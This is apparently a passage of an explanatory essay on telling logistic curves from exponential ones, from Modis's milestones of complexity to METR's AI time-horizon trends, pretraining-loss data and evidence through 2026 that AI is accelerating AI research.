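By 2025 Modis had identified his next milestone as the arrival of AI. He dated it to 2023, explaining that his dates mark when society began to feel a development's impact. He also restricted the analysis to human history, which left 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. The data were 128 events from three of the old lists, a new list of 25 that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited, and a few suggestions from scientists. He ran the fit twice, once with all the events and once with the 56 "major" ones, which appear at least twice in the data.

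The gap from the Internet to AI is 28 years, which is closer to the logistic's prediction of 38 years than to the exponential's 13.4. But it is also much shorter than the previous gap of 45 years, so the spacing between milestones has begun to shrink again.

When Modis refitted the logistic, its peak moved:

| | 2002 fit | 2025 fit, all events | 2025 fit, major events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, as a milestone number | 27.89 of 28 | 13.75 of 14 | 13.71 of 14 |
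| Peak, as a date | 1990 | 2016 | 2015 |
| Ceiling M | 0.1375 | 0.1945 | 0.1849 |
| Next milestone | 2033–38 | 2052 | 2050 |

The dates of the new peaks are calculated as before. For the major events, 1995 + 0.71 × 28 gives 2015. This is about 25 years later than the peak in the 2002 paper, and in both cases the peak falls roughly ten years before the time of writing. The ceiling, the total complexity the curve will ever accumulate, has risen by 34% to 41%. The two ceilings can be compared because the milestones before human history add almost nothing to the total.

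Modis considers the new results largely compatible with the old ones, since complexity is again at or near its maximum. However, the 2002 curve projected that the complexity added per milestone would fall after the Internet, and so far it has not. With AI in 2023 as the next milestone, the Internet's contribution becomes 1/28, or 0.036, the highest value in the series, and the curve declines only in its extrapolated part.

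The identity of the new milestone is also open to question, and Modis himself decides when his forecast has come true. In 2022, he still saw many developments since the Internet but none that compared with it. His 2026 paper describes the fourteenth milestone as "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". It thus includes the kind of development whose lasting importance he had doubted in the Facebook story. Social media were already widespread by then, so if he had made them a separate milestone, the gap after the Internet would have been much shorter.

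Modis expects the next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. If the gaps between milestones resumed shrinking by a factor of 2.13, it would arrive in about 2036. He now calls the method a heuristic indicator of complexity rather than a precise measure, and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

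### Complexity as the growth of entropy

Since 2022 Modis has supported the bell shape with an argument from physics. Modis defines entropy as the information content of a system, which increases with disorder, and complexity as the system's capacity to take in information at a given time. From these definitions he concludes that complexity is the rate at which entropy grows:

C = dS/dt

If entropy S follows an S-curve, complexity C must rise and then fall. Modis illustrates this with cream in coffee, which the physicist Sean Carroll and two colleagues have simulated. The arrangement is easy to describe at first, when the cream sits on top, and again after complete mixing. Complexity is greatest in between, when the cream forms swirls.

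In 2002, Modis read ΔC as the complexity that each milestone adds, so complexity keeps growing after ΔC peaks, only more slowly. Under this argument, the later papers treat the same values as the level of complexity, so the world becomes simpler after the peak. This much stronger forecast comes from the new definition rather than from new data.

The definition also fits poorly with the formula for importance. If a milestone's complexity is I/ΔT and lasts for ΔT, entropy grows by I during every gap. Modis expects milestones to continue forever at ever longer intervals, so entropy would have no ceiling. He gets an S-curve with a ceiling by adding up the complexity values without regard to how long each lasted.

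Modis says the equation "cannot be rigorously generalized in all cases". In a system at equilibrium, entropy stops changing, so the equation gives a complexity of exactly zero, which Modis says would be wrong. He therefore treats the relationship as a qualitative guide. The coffee is also a closed system, whereas Modis describes the world of his milestones as an open one. The Earth receives energy from the Sun and radiates heat into space, so the mixing in a closed cup is weak evidence of when complexity on Earth must peak.

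As rough support for a peak in the present, Modis notes that the Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and has about 5.5 billion years left. Its midlife is therefore some 450 million years in the future, so the comparison is too coarse to help choose between 1990 and 2015 as the date of the peak.

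## Telling the curves apart before the bend, and forecasts of AI

When Modis added AI to his milestones in 2025, his complexity curve got a higher ceiling and a later peak. The ceiling and midpoint tend to move together in any logistic fit, because early data contain almost no information about either one separately.

### A higher ceiling or a later midpoint

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator of the logistic formula is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. Leaving out the 1 gives

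X ≈ M e^(a(t − t₀))

Doubling the ceiling M doubles every value of this curve, and moving the midpoint t₀ one doubling time later halves every value, so making both changes leaves the early curve the same. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate a, but they fit almost any ceiling if the midpoint is adjusted to match.

By one estimate, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every 4.3 months. A tenfold higher ceiling adds 3.32 doublings, which delays the midpoint by about 14 months, and a thousandfold higher ceiling delays it by 43 months. A forecaster could therefore be very wrong about the ceiling and still date the bend to within a few years, but only if they had some reason to believe the ceiling lies in a particular range.

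Two logistic curves with the same early growth but different ceilings eventually separate. Suppose one ceiling is twice the other. When the lower curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the higher one is 1/(1 − p/2) times as large. The difference is 0.5% when the lower curve is at 1% of its ceiling, 5% at 10% and 33% at 50%. With data accurate to 10%, nobody could tell the two apart until the lower curve had reached about 18% of its ceiling.

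In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data with known errors. Their rule of thumb is that data covering at least half the curve, with errors below 10% on each point, give the ceiling to within 20% at 90% confidence. When growth has reached only 23% of the estimated ceiling, the error can reach 75%, the figure Modis attached to his world population of 1.75 trillion. Even that is optimistic, because the artificial data were logistic and a real process may follow some other curve.

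### What R-squared misses

Kurzweil judged his exponential trends by R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for. Modis objected that a high correlation doesn't make one curve a good representation of another, since a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated.

His example doesn't quite apply to a fitted trend line, since fitting already gives the line the right slope. But a bend barely lowers R-squared. The logistic curve from the worked example reaches half its ceiling in year 50, yet a straight line fitted to the logarithms of its values at ten-year intervals from year 0 to year 50 has an R-squared of 0.994.

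Modis preferred the chi-square test, and used it on US GDP in constant dollars. Chi-square was 1112 for the logistic and 3250 for the exponential, so he called the logistic fit three times better and concluded that growth would progressively slow from 2013 onwards. But yearly GDP figures go back only to 1929, and with about eighty data points, both values are far too high for a satisfactory fit. The test also requires the points to be independent, and neighbouring ones aren't, because recessions push GDP off its trend for years at a time.

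The slowdown hasn't come. US real GDP grew by about 2.5% a year between 2013 and 2024, according to the national accounts, compared with less than 2% a year in the previous decade, which included the financial crisis. GDP's yearly increase in dollars also grew, whereas it would have shrunk after the midpoint of a logistic curve.

### Time horizons

Most measures of AI can't settle the question, because they are percentages. Suppose the probability that an AI system solves a task is

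p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Let β be 1 and let h double every four months. On one-hour tasks, the success rate is 20% when h is 15 minutes. At intervals of eight months it then rises to 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%. The score follows an S-curve and flattens out, while h goes on growing exponentially.

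METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, therefore tracks h itself, which it calls the time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits the formula above to the results to get h. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's as about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

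In March 2025 METR found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace has since quickened. The exponential fit had an R-squared of 0.98, but the worked example shows that an exponential fitted to a logistic curve up to its midpoint can have a higher one. METR also calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing, but a logistic with a distant ceiling fits just as well as an exponential. METR's better reason for not using a logistic is that, with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

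### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025. On this fit, the growth rate had already peaked when the paper was published in February 2026.

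The date depends on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. A curve that doubles GPT-4's four minutes is then off by 4 minutes, or 16 when squared, while a curve that overstates GPT-5's horizon by just 10% is off by nearly 14 minutes, or 188 when squared. The 10% error counts about twelve times as much as the doubling, though on a logarithmic scale it would count about one-fiftieth as much. The newest few models therefore determine the fit. Their growth looks roughly straight over such a short stretch, and a logistic curve is straightest at its midpoint.

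Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a slowdown. They modelled the horizon as the product of two parts, the base model's ability and the improvement from training it to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. They estimated the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint, and then levels off. On this account, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. This is close to Modis's argument about envelope curves and has the same gap, because nobody knows how many breakthroughs are still to come.

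The statistical support for the two-part model is weak. Its mean squared error is 204 with S-shaped parts and 2,875 with exponential parts. But shrinking the reasoning term towards zero makes the exponential version almost identical to METR's own curve, which has an error of 340. The gap must therefore come largely from the fitting method, which wasn't designed to minimise this error. Ge and colleagues concede that such comparisons are unfair, and that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 under the bolder title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though the abstract still describes the goal as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

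Later models soon exceeded the simple logistic curve. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, two months before GPT-5 came out, so if GPT-5 lies on the curve, the ceiling must be below twice GPT-5's horizon, or about four and a half hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page in December 2025, seven weeks before the date of the preprint, but it isn't among the 15 models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours, and in May METR placed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview above 16 hours. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks in January, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

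The measurements had become very imprecise by then. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. If growth had reached its midpoint and the horizon was half what the exponential trend predicted, say 12 hours instead of 24, both values would have been well inside that interval. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite take a human eight hours or more (METR 2026). When a model solves most of those, its horizon could be almost anything above eight hours.

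### How long to expect a trend to last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists cases where people predicted too early that a trend would level off. The February curve comes first, and the list also includes repeated official forecasts that solar installations would level off and repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that it needn't end when someone analyses it. He says a forecaster should model the process behind the trend, as an epidemiologist does with an infection, or else assume that the trend will last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law.

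Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and gives a 22% chance that it will end within two more years. Under Lindy's law, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + r) of lasting at least r more. With T = 7 and r = 2 that is 7/9, which leaves 22% for an earlier end. (Seven more years is the median under this formula. The average is infinite.)

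The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says a trend's age should be measured from its last change, and METR's trend has changed since 2019. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Counting from 2024 makes the trend about two years old, which gives a 50% chance of a change within two more years. That change could be another acceleration, so neither figure is the probability that AI progress levels off.

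Lindy's law also assumes that people are equally likely to ask how much longer a trend will last at any point in its life. American oil production, one of Modis's cases, fitted an exponential from 1859 to 1951. In 1900 the rule would have predicted another 41 years of this trend, which lasted 51 more, and in 1930 it would have predicted another 71, when only 21 remained. People tend to ask about a trend once it has become conspicuous, which may be late in its life. The rule is a reasonable but rough default for someone who knows nothing else about the trend.

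*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attempts Alexander's first option. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Developers could raise spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once its share is sizeable, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the post predicted that slower progress would return in 2026 or 2027. This forecast is based on a cause that someone can check, which a fitted ceiling does not provide.

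### Four curves through the same data

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss tested whether METR's data favour any particular shape of curve. He treated the tasks like exam questions, giving each AI an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but also varies between tasks of equal length. Moss modelled four ways ability could grow over time. One is a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1).

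| Growth of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

All four fit the existing data about equally well. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data hardly changed his initial guess about the date. METR staff replied in the comments that their data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data and again found little difference in how well they fit, though none of the smooth curves fits a kink in 2024 well.

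The growth rate is much more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This matches the equations, where the data determine a but not M.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether equal steps in the horizon mean equal steps in ability. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty for an AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they warn that difficulty could have more flat or steep stretches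 among longer tasks. In a steep stretch, the horizon would grow more slowly even if ability kept rising at the same pace.

### The evidence up to December 2026

METR's autumn update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is almost nine times the highest ceiling that the February logistic allows. The two-part model is harder to rule out, because its projection stayed close to METR's until July 2026. But a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so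 there is no sign yet of the slowdown expected under both the two-part model and the argument about reinforcement learning.

However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. We can't tell from a time horizon measured on checkable tasks whether judgement is on the same curve.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which isn't capped at 100% as each benchmark is. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that the curve of best scores on the index bent upwards in mid-to-late 2024, when the scores began rising about twice as fast, and has kept roughly to that pace since.

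A third measure, pretraining loss, has changed more sharply. Developers first train a base model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This fits poorly with the two-part model, in which base ability had passed its midpoint in 2024 and was levelling off.

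gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep stretch is catching up and won't last. Loss also leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ge and colleagues were right to separate base models from reasoning, even if they declared the plateau in base models too soon.

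METR also investigated whether AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the redactions, also says that much of that evidence allowed several interpretations.

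nostalgebraist offers one of them. OpenAI's models sped up once, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning, and nobody credited AI assistance then. Anthropic's sped up once, by a similar factor, in late 2025. It could be the same improvement arriving later at a second company. A small experiment gives some support to the other side. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) assigned researchers at random to an older or a newer Claude model and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Better AI did speed up research here, but on one well-defined task.

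### Growth that speeds itself up

If AI does accelerate AI research, the logistic equation no longer describes the process, because its growth rate a is supposed to be constant. Suppose instead that the growth rate is proportional to the level already reached:

dX/dt = bX²(1 − X/M)

where b is a constant. Far below the ceiling this is hyperbolic growth. The ceiling still stops it, but the warning signs come later. In an ordinary logistic, percentage growth falls from the start. Here it rises until X reaches half the ceiling, and the yearly additions go on rising until two-thirds. Doubling times could therefore keep shrinking until only a factor of two remained.

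Real feedback is probably weaker than this, since researchers also need computing power and time for experiments. If the ceiling M is fixed, any speed-up also makes the plateau arrive sooner. But AI systems that do research might also find the successor technologies that Kurzweil's argument relies on. M would then rise along with X, and past data would be an even poorer guide to where growth ends.
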